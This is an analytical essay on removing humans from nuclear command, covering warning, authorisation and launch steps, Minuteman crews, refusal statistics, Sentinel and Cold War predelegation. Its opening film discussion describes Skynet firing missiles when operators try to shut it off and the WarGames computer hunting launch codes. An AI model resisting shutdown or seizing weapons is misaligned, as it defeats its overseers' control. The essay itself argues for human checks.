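# Removing human decisions from strategic defence: launch crews, political command and the machines proposed for each

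## The steps from warning to launch, and who takes them

"Human decisions are removed from strategic defense" is a line from *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, a 1991 film in which an American military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war. Since the 1950s, several nuclear powers have planned, and sometimes built, arrangements that allow their forces to act without one of the people who normally control them. A political leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and military officers carry out the decision. The leader still decides if a machine replaces the officers, but a machine that replaces the leader takes over the decision itself, even if every officer remains in place. The film's line could describe either arrangement, so the two are easy to confuse.

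### The wording of the two films

In *Terminator 2*, a robot from the future tells the heroine, Sarah Connor, how the war began. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a paper on teaching that uses the film as a case study, reprints the exchange. A company named Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers and fits them to every stealth bomber. The bombers then fly "fully unmanned", with a perfect record. After a funding bill passes, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, human decisions are removed from strategic defence, and the system starts to learn at a geometric rate. It becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires its missiles at Russia because the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

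The bomber crews had gone by then, according to the robot. Perhaps computers had also replaced the officers in the missile silos, or the President had handed over the choice to go to war, or both. Skynet's ability to launch suggests that no crew was left who could stop it. But it launches in revolt against its operators, so the launch is poor evidence that anyone had given it the authority. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* assumes that Skynet's makers gave it control of the nuclear arsenal, and concludes that they should not have. The film's technical script reviewer, in an account on Shinyverse, described the machine's job more loosely as flying bombers and managing a global defence system.

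John Badham's 1983 thriller *WarGames* opens in an underground launch control centre, where two officers receive what looks like a real order to fire. One of them refuses to carry it out until he has spoken to someone on the telephone. The order turns out to be a drill, and about a fifth of the crews have refused as he did. In the next scene, quoted in Frame Rated's *WARGAMES (1983)*, the engineer John McKittrick complains that missile commanders "refuse to turn their keys when the computer tells them to", and another character corrects him, "You mean when the president orders them to." McKittrick's remedy, quoted by IT Brew, is to "get the men out of the loop" and have an electronic relay carry out the launch order instead.

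McKittrick's plan removes the launch crews because they refused to launch, and the President still gives the order. But Mandel, in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, points out that the plan also assigns strategic decisions to the War Operation Plan Response computer, which simulates nuclear wars all day and looks for ways to improve its score. Later in the film this computer tries to find the launch codes by trial and error, which it would hardly need to do if its owners had given it the authority to fire. It comes close to launching because the control centres no longer have officers, who had been a check on false orders as well as an obstacle to real ones.

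General James Hartinger met the film's writers during their research. He then ran the North American Aerospace Defense Command, whose headquarters was the basis for the film's war room. One of the film's makers told MEL Magazine that Hartinger liked the message, "don't get humans out of the loop".

### Four steps

A retaliatory launch takes four steps: warning (is there an attack?), authorisation (shall we use the weapons?), transmission (is this order genuine?) and execution (the launch itself). A first strike starts at authorisation. The sensors, links, procedures and people involved in these steps make up a country's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on American NC3, a short briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, all supporting the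 President's authority over nuclear use.

Warning is already mostly automated. Infrared satellites detect missile launches, and ground radars track the incoming missiles. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines their readings with those of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. It relies on "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that work on different physical principles (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025). This guards against false alarms, since a glint of sunlight may fool an infrared sensor but should not appear on radar. The assessment then goes to the President and military leaders, who have little time to question it. Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, put the time available at up to 30 minutes for an attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles, and at as little as five for some of the newer, shorter-range missiles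 then in development.

If the sensors report an attack or something unusual, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and others. They may advise, but only the President decides whether to launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control attributes this sole authority to the President's constitutional role as Commander in Chief, and adds that the military advisers must then "transmit and implement" the order. An earlier edition, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *CRS Defense Primers*, states that the President needs no concurrence from military advisers or Congress. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, described his job as giving advice.

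The President's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military. In August 1945, after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, American forces planned to use a third bomb on 19 August. President Truman learned of the plan and told his commanders to use no more atomic weapons without his explicit approval. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) traces presidential control to this instruction. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, sole authority and past reforms were meant to stop a rogue commander or a mistake in a silo from causing an unauthorised launch. Reformers now want to guard against a President who orders an unwise first strike, which the existing procedure does very little to prevent.

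After the President decides, the order must reach bombers in the air, submarines under water and missiles in silos across the Midwest, quite possibly during an attack. The military therefore uses hardened communications satellites and aircraft such as the E-6B Mercury, which relays orders to submarines and can also serve as an airborne launch control centre. The officers who pass on the order have no share in the decision. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, told Congress in a 2021 memo that he was part of the "chain of communication", a phrase that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) repeats.

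These officers must verify that the order came from the President, but it is not their job to judge whether it is wise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, service members must carry out all legal orders to launch. An officer may refuse an unlawful order, but an unwise order can still be lawful, and a crew that sees only the order has little basis for judging whether it is lawful or wise.

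Execution falls to bomber crews, submarine crews, and the launch crews who turn keys for the land-based missiles. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress included a policy statement that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a presidential decision. "Positive" here means that somebody has to act before a weapon is launched. The crews have no right to reject a genuine and lawful order because they think it a mistake, but they can physically disobey it by not acting. McKittrick wants his relay in order to remove that possibility.

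### Two meanings of "strategic defence"

The second half of the film's line is also ambiguous. In one sense, a country defends itself by deterrence, threatening to retaliate so heavily that nobody attacks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, this kind of deterrence depends on the belief that the American military would strike back as soon as the President gives a legal order. When it works, it persuades the enemy's leader not to attack, but it cannot stop missiles that have been launched. A crew that might not turn its keys makes the threat less believable, which is why the engineers in *WarGames* regard a humane officer as a defect.

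In the other sense, strategic defence means shooting down missiles before they land. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-shield programme that President Reagan announced in 1983 in the hope of making nuclear weapons obsolete, took its name from this usage. *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989), by the programme's own historian, presents its early history as a history of ballistic missile defence. *Terminator 2* reached cinemas while the programme was still running, so its first audiences may well have taken "strategic defense" to mean a missile shield. Skynet's weapons, though, are bombers and missiles with targets in Russia, which belong to deterrence. One version of the *WarGames* script did put an intelligent program in charge of a defensive laser in space, but the writers dropped the idea as too speculative.

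The reasons for removing people differ between retaliation and interception. Retaliation has to be certain, and people may refuse, or die before they can order it. Interception has to be fast, especially in the boost phase, the first minutes of a ballistic missile's flight while its engines burn, and people may be too slow. Firing an interceptor at a false alarm usually wastes only the interceptor, but firing a retaliatory missile starts a war.

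### Automatic, semi-automatic, and a human in the loop

Once someone switches it on, an automatic system runs from sensor reading to launch without human action. The best-known fictional example is the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which detonates by itself if American nuclear forces attack the Soviet Union. Klare quotes a proposal that comes close to this, in which two American commentators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, describe a system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces.

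A semi-automatic system carries out some of the steps and then waits for a person. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after the death of the leadership, is semi-automatic by Klare's description, because it alerts launch officers who may then fire without further orders. This is the reverse of McKittrick's proposal in *WarGames*, which removes the crews but keeps the leader.

"Human in the loop" describes an arrangement in which a weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular use. A leader who switches on an automatic system in January has not approved the launch it makes in June. The definition does not specify which person must approve, so McKittrick's relay meets it if the President gives the order, and Perimeter meets it if the officers are free not to launch. The American commitment is wider. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy,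 the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warning stage and "executing" covers the launch crews, so the relay would break this promise even with the President in full command.

Analysts disagree about how far back from the launch decision AI should be kept out. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former officials, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021, while at the White House, that the government rule out AI for nuclear decision-making. McGuire rejects the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) as a garbled version of that idea. McGuire expects AI to be a great help in early warning, but says the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the President. Klare doubts that this limit would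 hold. If machines assess the enemy's intentions and narrow down the possible responses, a President with a few minutes to choose may just take their advice, and the final authority is then human mainly in form. Both can be right, about different machines. A program that draws up the list of options affects what the President can choose in a way that a program filtering radar noise does not, though both can be described as "informing" the decision.

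When an arrangement removes a person, it helps to ask which person it removes and what that person could have refused or corrected. An officer at the warning stage can correct a false alarm. The President can refuse to launch even when the attack is real. Those who relay the order can catch a forgery, and a launch crew can, as a last resort, refuse to turn its keys. These checks cannot replace one another. Suppose a false alarm convinces the President, who orders a launch. The order is genuine and, as far as anyone further down can tell, lawful, so it passes the check on its origin and the crews carry it out as trained. A human is involved at every step, but once the warning officers have let the alarm through, only a sceptical President or a disobedient crew can prevent the war.

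## Minuteman launch crews and the case for replacing them

In real life, the officers McKittrick wants to replace would be Minuteman crews. Minuteman III is the only land-based intercontinental missile in American service, and the Air Force keeps up to 400 of them ready in 450 silos around bases in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. Nobody works in the silos themselves, but each squadron of 50 has five underground launch control centres, and two officers at a time staff each centre. With 45 centres, about 90 people are on duty at any moment. Cowboy State Daily's *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker* (2025) describes a visit to the Wyoming missile field, where pairs of officers still wait in capsules 60 to 100 feet underground for an order from the President.

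### From the message to the key turn

The order reaches the centre as an Emergency Action Message, a coded text in a fixed format, over several separate voice and data links. If it comes by voice, the officers copy it onto a template and check that it is complete. If part of it is garbled, they can ask for a repeat or get the missing piece from another centre. They then authenticate the message by comparing parts of it with coded documents they already hold. For a launch order, these are one-time codes in sealed containers, and any damage to a container voids the code inside.

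Most of these details come from *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, University of Arkansas Press's online appendix to Stumpf's 2020 book *Minuteman*. The appendix also records an old maxim from the missile fields that if the cook brings you a launch order with your lunch, and it is complete and authenticates, you act on it. Crews check only the message, regardless of who delivered it.

The launch keys and authentication documents sit in a small red box with two combination locks, so that neither officer can open it alone. After taking out the keys, the crew has to enable the missiles by sending them an unlock code. Major Christopher Picinni, who managed the codes at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, compared this step to cocking a pistol (Wiese, *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the procedure). A valid order has to contain the unlock code, so a crew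 without an order should not be able to enable the missiles.

The unlock code may not have been a barrier to a rogue crew before 1977. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman officer in the early 1970s who later studied nuclear command for Congress, claimed that until that year the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever enabled or launched a Minuteman, but Blair (2015) stood by his claim.

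The crew also sends a preparatory command that sets which war plan the missiles will follow. Then the officers turn their keys. At Delta One, now a historic site, the two switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. On the present console, the two officers must turn a key and three other switches at the same moment to send a "launch vote", which can go to any number of the squadron's 50 missiles. Launching them requires votes from two different centres (20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*).

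After the second vote, the equipment automatically runs a last check, opens the silo, withdraws the cable from the missile and ignites the first stage, all in under a minute. According to the National Park Service, the crew's whole task takes less than five minutes and the flight takes about half an hour.

### Lone votes, inhibit commands and the aircraft

The second vote is meant to stop a crew from starting a war by itself. As a further safeguard, crews can cancel a launch by sending an inhibit command. They test this command on every missile every day with the real inhibit code, whereas the daily test of the enabling device uses a dummy code and stops just short of arming.

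A crew that disliked a genuine order could also mutiny by using the inhibit command to try to cancel everyone else's launch. The designers therefore let several centres together override one that is trying to inhibit an authorised launch, as Picinni explained to Wiese. The Air Force has names for the two conflicting goals here. "Positive control" is the ability to launch whenever the President orders it, despite any obstacle, and "nuclear surety" is the ability to prevent any other launch.

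Minuteman missiles normally need two votes to launch, but one can suffice as a back-up, presumably for a squadron in which only one centre has survived. In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* (2010), Blair described how the missiles treat an illicit command. They wait "30 minutes or so" for crews to cancel it, and launch if none does. Picinni told Wiese that one crew "can't launch by themselves", but on Blair's account this is true only while some other crew is alive, connected and paying attention.

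If an attack destroys the launch control centres, a crew aboard a command aircraft can launch the missiles by radio, using the Airborne Launch Control System. The system normally has no control over the missiles. It gains control when the crews on the ground allow it, or by default when a silo loses contact with its launch control centres. The airborne crew can launch and inhibit missiles and test the radio links, but it gets no status reports from the silos, so it fires without knowing which missiles are fit to fly. In one test at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, crews turned their keys on a live missile that had been made safe, and the silo door opened. The test also checked that the aircraft could send launch codes to the missile.

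The aircraft also matters to the argument about refusal. Picinni's example of its use was a missile field in which every officer had somehow been compromised. The aircraft can be used to bypass disobedient crews as well as dead ones, but only if its own crew is willing to act.

### What a crew may judge

Officially, a launch crew decides only whether a message is complete and authentic. The Air Force tests every officer's knowledge of the procedure at least monthly and expects the responses to be automatic.

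In practice, launch crews have no room for interpretation once the codes match. Colonel Johnny Galbert, who commanded the missile wing at F.E. Warren, described a larger role for them in a 2023 Associated Press report carried by Newsday. He wanted young officers "to make that decision" and to interpret what headquarters was telling them.

During Richard Nixon's presidency, Major Harold Hering took a missile training class at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He had flown rescue helicopters through several tours in Vietnam and expected promotion to lieutenant colonel. In the class, he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the class. Hering argued before a board of inquiry that an officer's oath covers only lawful orders, so he had to be able to recognise one. The Air Force replied that the information was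 beyond his "need to know". He answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge, and he left the service after two years of appeals.

Ron Rosenbaum, who tells this story in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), summarizes Hering's question as "Who authenticates the authenticator?" The procedure establishes only that an order is the President's. James Schlesinger, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, apparently had the same worry and reportedly asked commanders to check any unusual order from the President with him first. This improvised request could not have reached a crew holding an authentic message.

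Hering became a long-haul truck driver, then a counsellor for the Salvation Army, and volunteered on a suicide crisis line. He told Rosenbaum that he had thought his actions proper "but felt shame", and that he would ask the question again. He also wondered whether he had been a good match for the job. By the Air Force's standards he was not, since its screening programme for people who handle nuclear weapons is designed to identify as unreliable both officers who might launch without an order and those who might not turn the key when they get one.

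### How many would refuse

There is little public evidence about real refusals. The best comes from a lawsuit by Captain Larry Tilley, whom the Air Force drafted into missile duty in 1980 after years of excellent reports in other work. At Vandenberg, Tilley said he had a moral objection to using nuclear weapons offensively. He then learned in a briefing that an unprovoked first strike was against American policy, and said he could turn the key. The Air Force suspended his training anyway, barred him permanently from nuclear duties and discharged him.

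The U.S. Claims Court (1989) ruled the discharge unlawful because Air Force regulations called for moving such officers to other work. But the court said that the military should judge whether Tilley belonged in a missile crew, and that a crew had no room "for any wavering or hesitation", even from an officer who insisted only that the launch be retaliatory or that the target be military.

An Air Force official defending the discharge had disclosed that the service removed 49 missile officers on moral grounds in fiscal years 1979 to 1985, about seven a year. This is a small number for a force that then had 100 launch control centres, with 200 officers at the consoles at any one time and many more taking turns with them. But it counts only officers who admitted to doubts and lost their careers. It leaves out anyone the Air Force reassigned, anyone who kept quiet, and anyone who would have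 discovered a doubt only with the key in hand. A lieutenant colonel testified for Tilley that concerns about using the weapons were common among people in missile training. The court also saw that officers who want to stay will not be honest about their doubts if admitting them ends their careers.

Drills do not show whether crews would refuse to launch, either. According to the court, only the release and enabling codes distinguish a real launch from practice. An officer who turns a key in a simulator every month has shown skill and obedience, but has never had to choose to kill anyone. To measure refusal, the Air Force would have to convince crews that a drill was real, as it does in *WarGames*.

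### The film's 22 per cent

In the film, 22 per cent of the missile commanders fail to launch, and officials treat this as a crisis. Under the real voting rule it would hardly be one, because any two of a squadron's five centres can launch all 50 missiles. The launch would be stopped only if at least four centres refused.

Suppose each centre votes to launch with probability *p* and that *n* centres are working. The chance of getting at least two votes is

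1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

The first subtraction removes the case in which no centre votes, and the second removes the case in which exactly one does. With *p* = 0.78 and *n* = 5, these probabilities are about 0.0005 and 0.0091, so the squadron launches about 99 per cent of the time.

The film's figure may be kinder to the crews than it looks, because either officer can stop a centre from voting. If each of the two refuses independently 22 per cent of the time, a centre votes with probability 0.78 × 0.78, or about 0.61. The squadron then launches about 92 per cent of the time. An attack that destroys some of the centres makes refusal count for more:

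| Centres still working | Launch, if 22% of centres refuse | Launch, if 22% of officers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 92% |
| 4 | 96% | 83% |
| 3 | 88% | 66% |
| 2 | 61% | 37% |

All of these figures would be higher if they included the single-vote back-up and the aircraft. They also assume that crews who refuse do not try to block the launch. If each of the five centres has a 22 per cent chance of refusing, at least one refuses about 71 per cent of the time. If a single inhibit command could block the squadron for good, most launches would fail, which explains why the designers let several centres overrule one. At least two centres refuse about 30 per cent of the time, and if they sent inhibit commands, the result would depend on exactly how the override works.

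The least realistic assumption is that crews decide independently. They attend a briefing on the state of the world before each shift, and once underground they can talk to other centres. Suppose an authentic order arrives with no crisis in the news and no change in alert level. Every crew would find it strange for the same reason, and they could discuss it. Refusals would then come in clusters, which could stop a launch, though scattered refusals by individual conscience rarely would. If the five centres always acted alike, the 99 per cent would fall to 78.

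### What a relay would gain

A relay of McKittrick's kind leaves the President's decision untouched, so it would not answer Hering's question, which was about the President.

The main argument for a relay is certainty of launch, since a machine cannot refuse on grounds of conscience. But at the film's refusal rate, a relay adds about one percentage point for an intact squadron. The gain is larger in a squadron that has lost most of its launch control centres, but there the aircraft already offers a remedy. A planner who feared enough refusals to matter could also add another way of casting launch votes, which would cost less than rebuilding the force around a machine.

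Crews also fail in more mundane ways. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot, in North Dakota, did poorly in an inspection of its launch operations, and two months later 17 of its officers temporarily lost their authority to launch (New Hampshire Public Radio (2013)). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reported that crews at two bases that year left the blast door open while one of the officers slept, although napping is allowed only with the door closed. An insider could also abuse his position. Blair told Rosenbaum that as a launch officer he had worked out how to fire his missiles without authorisation. A relay would not fall asleep or go rogue, but the people who programmed and maintained it still could.

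Replacing the crews would save little time, because computers already do the slow parts of the job. In the mid-1990s the Air Force installed a console called REACT (Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting), which pieces together orders that arrive in fragments over different links. It also cut the time needed to retarget missiles from 30 or 40 minutes to a few. A relay could save at most the few minutes that the officers now need to authenticate the order, enable the missiles and turn their keys. Those minutes would be of some use with enemy warheads half an hour away, but the President would probably use them to take longer over the decision.

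The savings would also be small. In 2007 the Air Force tried to economise on crews by moving to three-person shifts of 72 hours, which saved almost two million miles of driving and nearly half the fuel. It later went back to pairs on 24-hour shifts because the expected savings in manpower never appeared and training suffered (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Shift Model for Missileers*). Removing the crews altogether would certainly save more than that, but the silos would still need guards and maintenance teams, and the relay would have to meet a standard of reliability required of few computers.

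### What the officers prevent

The usual case for keeping crews is that they guard against false orders. A computer can easily do part of this job, which is to compare a code in a message with a code in a sealed container. A forgery good enough to pass the computer's check would probably also deceive two lieutenants. Minuteman already uses automatic checks of this kind. When a crew sends new targeting data to a missile, equipment at a second centre compares the transmission as it goes out, and any mismatch aborts it (*ICBM Command and Control*, by Adkins, an Air Force major who worked on the system).

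A relay cannot detect that an authentic order makes no sense. A crew might, because it may know that the world was calm an hour ago or that the neighbouring centre has received something different. Training discourages crews from acting on such knowledge, and the Air Force tries to remove people who would. Still, the crews' judgement is the only check left once a stolen code or a deceived President has got past the earlier ones. It is also the only check left on an unlawful order, though a crew could recognise only a flagrant case, and nearly all the crews would have to agree to refuse.

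The argument from intrusion is stronger, because the crews can watch the missiles and cancel commands they did not send, which the Air Force wants them to do. On 23 October 2010 they lost this ability for about 45 minutes, when 50 missiles in Wyoming dropped out of contact with all five of their launch control centres. The Air Force blamed a mechanical part. Routine queries to the missiles had fallen out of sync and jammed the line, and the crews diagnosed and isolated the fault (Air & Space Forces Magazine). A spokesman said the public had never been in danger (Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*).

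Blair thought this missed the point, because a 45-minute outage is longer than the 30 or so minutes that missiles wait for a cancellation. If an intruder had sent a launch command through the radio receivers meant for the aircraft, or by splicing into the buried cables, nobody could have stopped it in time. The intruder would also have needed the unlock codes, and Blair called the scenario remote, but he had precedents for parts of it. In the 1990s a Pentagon-led investigation found an unprotected electronic way into the network that carries launch orders to submarines, and in 1993 unauthorised people aboard a command aircraft had access to a book of unlock codes.

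Blair was arguing for taking missiles off high alert, not writing about relays. But a force without crews would always be in something like the Wyoming squadron's position, with no officer watching for an unauthorized command. Engineers could build a second machine to monitor the first, but an intruder who understood one might well understand both. Fooling a crew takes a different kind of attack from fooling a computer. This is the best reason to keep the officers, and it holds even if they would never disobey the President.

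### Fewer centres on Sentinel

The Air Force is keeping its launch crews. Its next missile, Sentinel, should enter service in Wyoming in the early 2030s, and some Minuteman missiles will stay in use into the 2050s. The Associated Press noted in 2023 that technology could automate the whole launch process, but teams of officers would still validate the order and carry it out.

Each wing will have eight Sentinel launch control centres in place of its 15 Minuteman ones, or 24 across the force, plus a command centre on each base (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring ‘More Capability Faster,’ Top Commanders Say*). The number of officers need not fall by half. Lieutenant Colonel John Mayer, who runs the Sentinel preparations at Malmstrom, said in April 2026 that each centre may have more people than a Minuteman one (The Electric's *Sentinel work continuing; officials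 considering local impact* (2026)). With crews of two, 48 officers would be on duty in the missile fields at a time, but the Air Force has not committed to pairs.

Sentinel will change the wiring more than the staffing. Today the three squadrons in a wing have separate networks, and a crew in one squadron cannot see or command another's missiles. Sentinel's fibre-optic cables will join the whole wing, so that everyone across the missile field can see and operate the system. Adkins wrote in the mid-2000s that with fibre a squadron could manage with one centre instead of the current five, and that a single crew might command any missile in the wing, or even in the entire force.

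A wider network also gives attackers more to target. Officers at F.E. Warren say that Minuteman has "protection through antiquity", since modern computers can barely communicate with it and an intruder would have to dig to reach the cables. Sentinel will also run on a closed network, with extra security within it and at its edges, but it depends on a lot of new software, which the Government Accountability Office has rated a high risk. Officers who can spot and cancel a false command are therefore more useful than before.

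The crews may do less to stop a genuine order. If Sentinel kept the two-vote rule and let any centre vote on any missile in its wing, seven of the eight centres would have to refuse to stop a launch. At the film's refusal rate, and again assuming that refusals are independent, the missiles would launch 99.98 per cent of the time.

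## Authority given to officers in advance: Eisenhower's instructions and Britain's sealed letters

A launch crew acts on an authentic order, and for part of the Cold War that order did not have to come from the President. Dwight Eisenhower gave senior officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, an arrangement known as predelegation. It needed no new machine, because a general could authorise the weapons' use in the President's place and the crews under his command would have carried out his order like any other.

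Historians learned of the instructions only in the early 1980s. The National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, later published the documents in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) and further releases. Some of the text is still censored.

### Nuclear rockets against bombers

Eisenhower's grants of advance authority began with air defence. In 1954 he asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a panel of scientists and engineers on the danger of surprise attack. Anti-aircraft weapons of the time had difficulty hitting fast, high-flying bombers, but a nuclear warhead's much larger blast could make up for a near miss. In February 1955 the panel recommended that nuclear warheads become the main armament of American air defence. It also wanted the defenders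 to attack bombers as soon as they detected them, which left hardly any time to ask the President, so it called for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

The panel saw little risk to people on the ground, because the warheads were small and would explode high up. Together they would release about as much energy as one strategic weapon. Eisenhower signed the authorisation on 18 April 1956. The following year, five Air Force officers volunteered to stand in the Nevada desert while a Genie, a nuclear rocket carried by fighter aircraft, exploded 18,000 feet above them. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

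Eisenhower meant to keep the authority secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, explained it to *U.S. News & World Report* in 1957. He said the President had given him approval to use any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". Partridge added that he would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

The same argument from speed applies to missile defence, but a mistake here would have had worse consequences than a wasted interceptor. A battery that misidentified an aircraft could have set off a nuclear explosion over its own country during a crisis. The historian Christopher Bright, whose research the National Security Archive presents, suggests that these defensive weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because so many units had them and could have used them without a further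 order.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tried to limit this authority by allowing only conventional explosives in the defence of Florida. General John Gerhart, by then in charge of air defence, asked whether his advance authority still applied if bombers came from Cuba. He also pointed out that most batteries of Nike-Hercules, the Army's anti-aircraft missile, had no conventional warheads. The Chiefs repeated that the defence of Florida would be non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" pointed to a wider attack. An officer in their war room then checked Gerhart's claim and found it mostly true, though 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The battalion on its way to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, so the restriction could work there, but the same order would have left batteries across most of the country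 with almost nothing to fire.

### Instructions for retaliation

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines for a much broader authority, which covered attacks on the United States and on its forces abroad. Officials spent the next two years turning the guidelines into instructions, which they revised until May 1960. The recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the text, with some passages still missing.

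The instructions ruled out a nuclear response to minor clashes. They applied if a submarine launched missiles at the United States, for example, or if Soviet or Chinese forces made a major assault on a large American force overseas. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the President or a successor. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Johnson, and the National Security Archive describes them as follows:

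| Situation | Must the commander try to consult? | What he may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers on their way, or submarines about to launch at the United States | No | Those targets, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Yes | Soviet territory, on the order of the head of Strategic Air Command |
| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Yes | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States is also under attack |

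The instructions for the head of Strategic Air Command set strict conditions. A nuclear attack on the United States had to have "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the President had approved, and the Joint Chiefs had to be out of reach (State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). The Atlantic commander had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets (State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*). Bombers, unlike ballistic missiles, therefore left some time to correct a mistake.

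The rules for forces overseas were looser. They did not distinguish clearly between nuclear and conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a conventional invasion of West Germany if he himself judged that his forces faced destruction. Burr notes that Eisenhower had reservations about this, although it matched NATO's plans for early nuclear use in a major European war.

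### The case for it, and the worries

If only the President can order retaliation, an enemy might hope to escape it by killing him in the first minutes of a war. Killing him gains the enemy much less once several generals can also give the order. But this deters an enemy only if he knows or suspects it, and Eisenhower wanted the broader instructions kept to six or seven commanders, who had to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. Soviet planners may have guessed that such instructions existed. If they had not, the instructions made retaliation more likely after an attack but did little to prevent one.

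Predelegation also gave more people the power to start a nuclear war. A commander under attack had to "make every effort" to consult the President, but only so far as this was "consistent with the preservation of his command". He would have had to judge for himself how long he could safely keep trying, quite possibly with broken communications and poor information.

At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. That December he insisted that the top commanders get his specific approval before passing the authority down, for instance to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe. He tightened the drafts of the instructions so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also asked Thomas Gates, the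 Deputy Secretary of Defense, to meet the commanders and make sure that they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the text.

John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their soil or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower thought secrecy would prevent this. He also trusted his commanders and believed Soviet leaders would not knowingly choose their own destruction, so he could tolerate risks he expected never to face.

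The National Security Archive argues that the instructions were partly a restraint, because they would have kept a clash over Berlin from automatically becoming an all-out war. The text supports this, but the first comprehensive American war plan, drawn up in 1960, called for massive nuclear use at the outset, and Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war. A commander in Europe who strictly followed his instructions might still have set off the all-out war they were meant to prevent.

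### What later presidents kept

Kennedy left the instructions in force, and in March 1964 Johnson approved essentially the same ones. That year his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. In September Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

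The declassified papers cover the years after 1964 in much less detail. The authority for air defence had lost its purpose by 1986, when the United States retired the last of its nuclear anti-aircraft weapons. It is unclear what happened to the other advance authority. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of predelegation still existed, and the Clinton White House would not comment. Three years later the Pentagon apparently opposed releasing the full instructions because parts of them related to current war plans (Burr). The President's sole authority over nuclear weapons does not show that predelegation has ended, since a President can presumably delegate that authority.

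### The letters of last resort

Every new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each submarine that carries the country's Trident nuclear missiles. Andy Burnham faced the task in July 2026. According to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), the Chief of the Defence Staff and other officers bring the new prime minister several drafts, which he or she may use or ignore, and someone installs a shredder in the room for discarded versions. Each submarine keeps its letter in a safe inside another safe. The letter applies only if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to make nuclear decisions in the prime minister's place.

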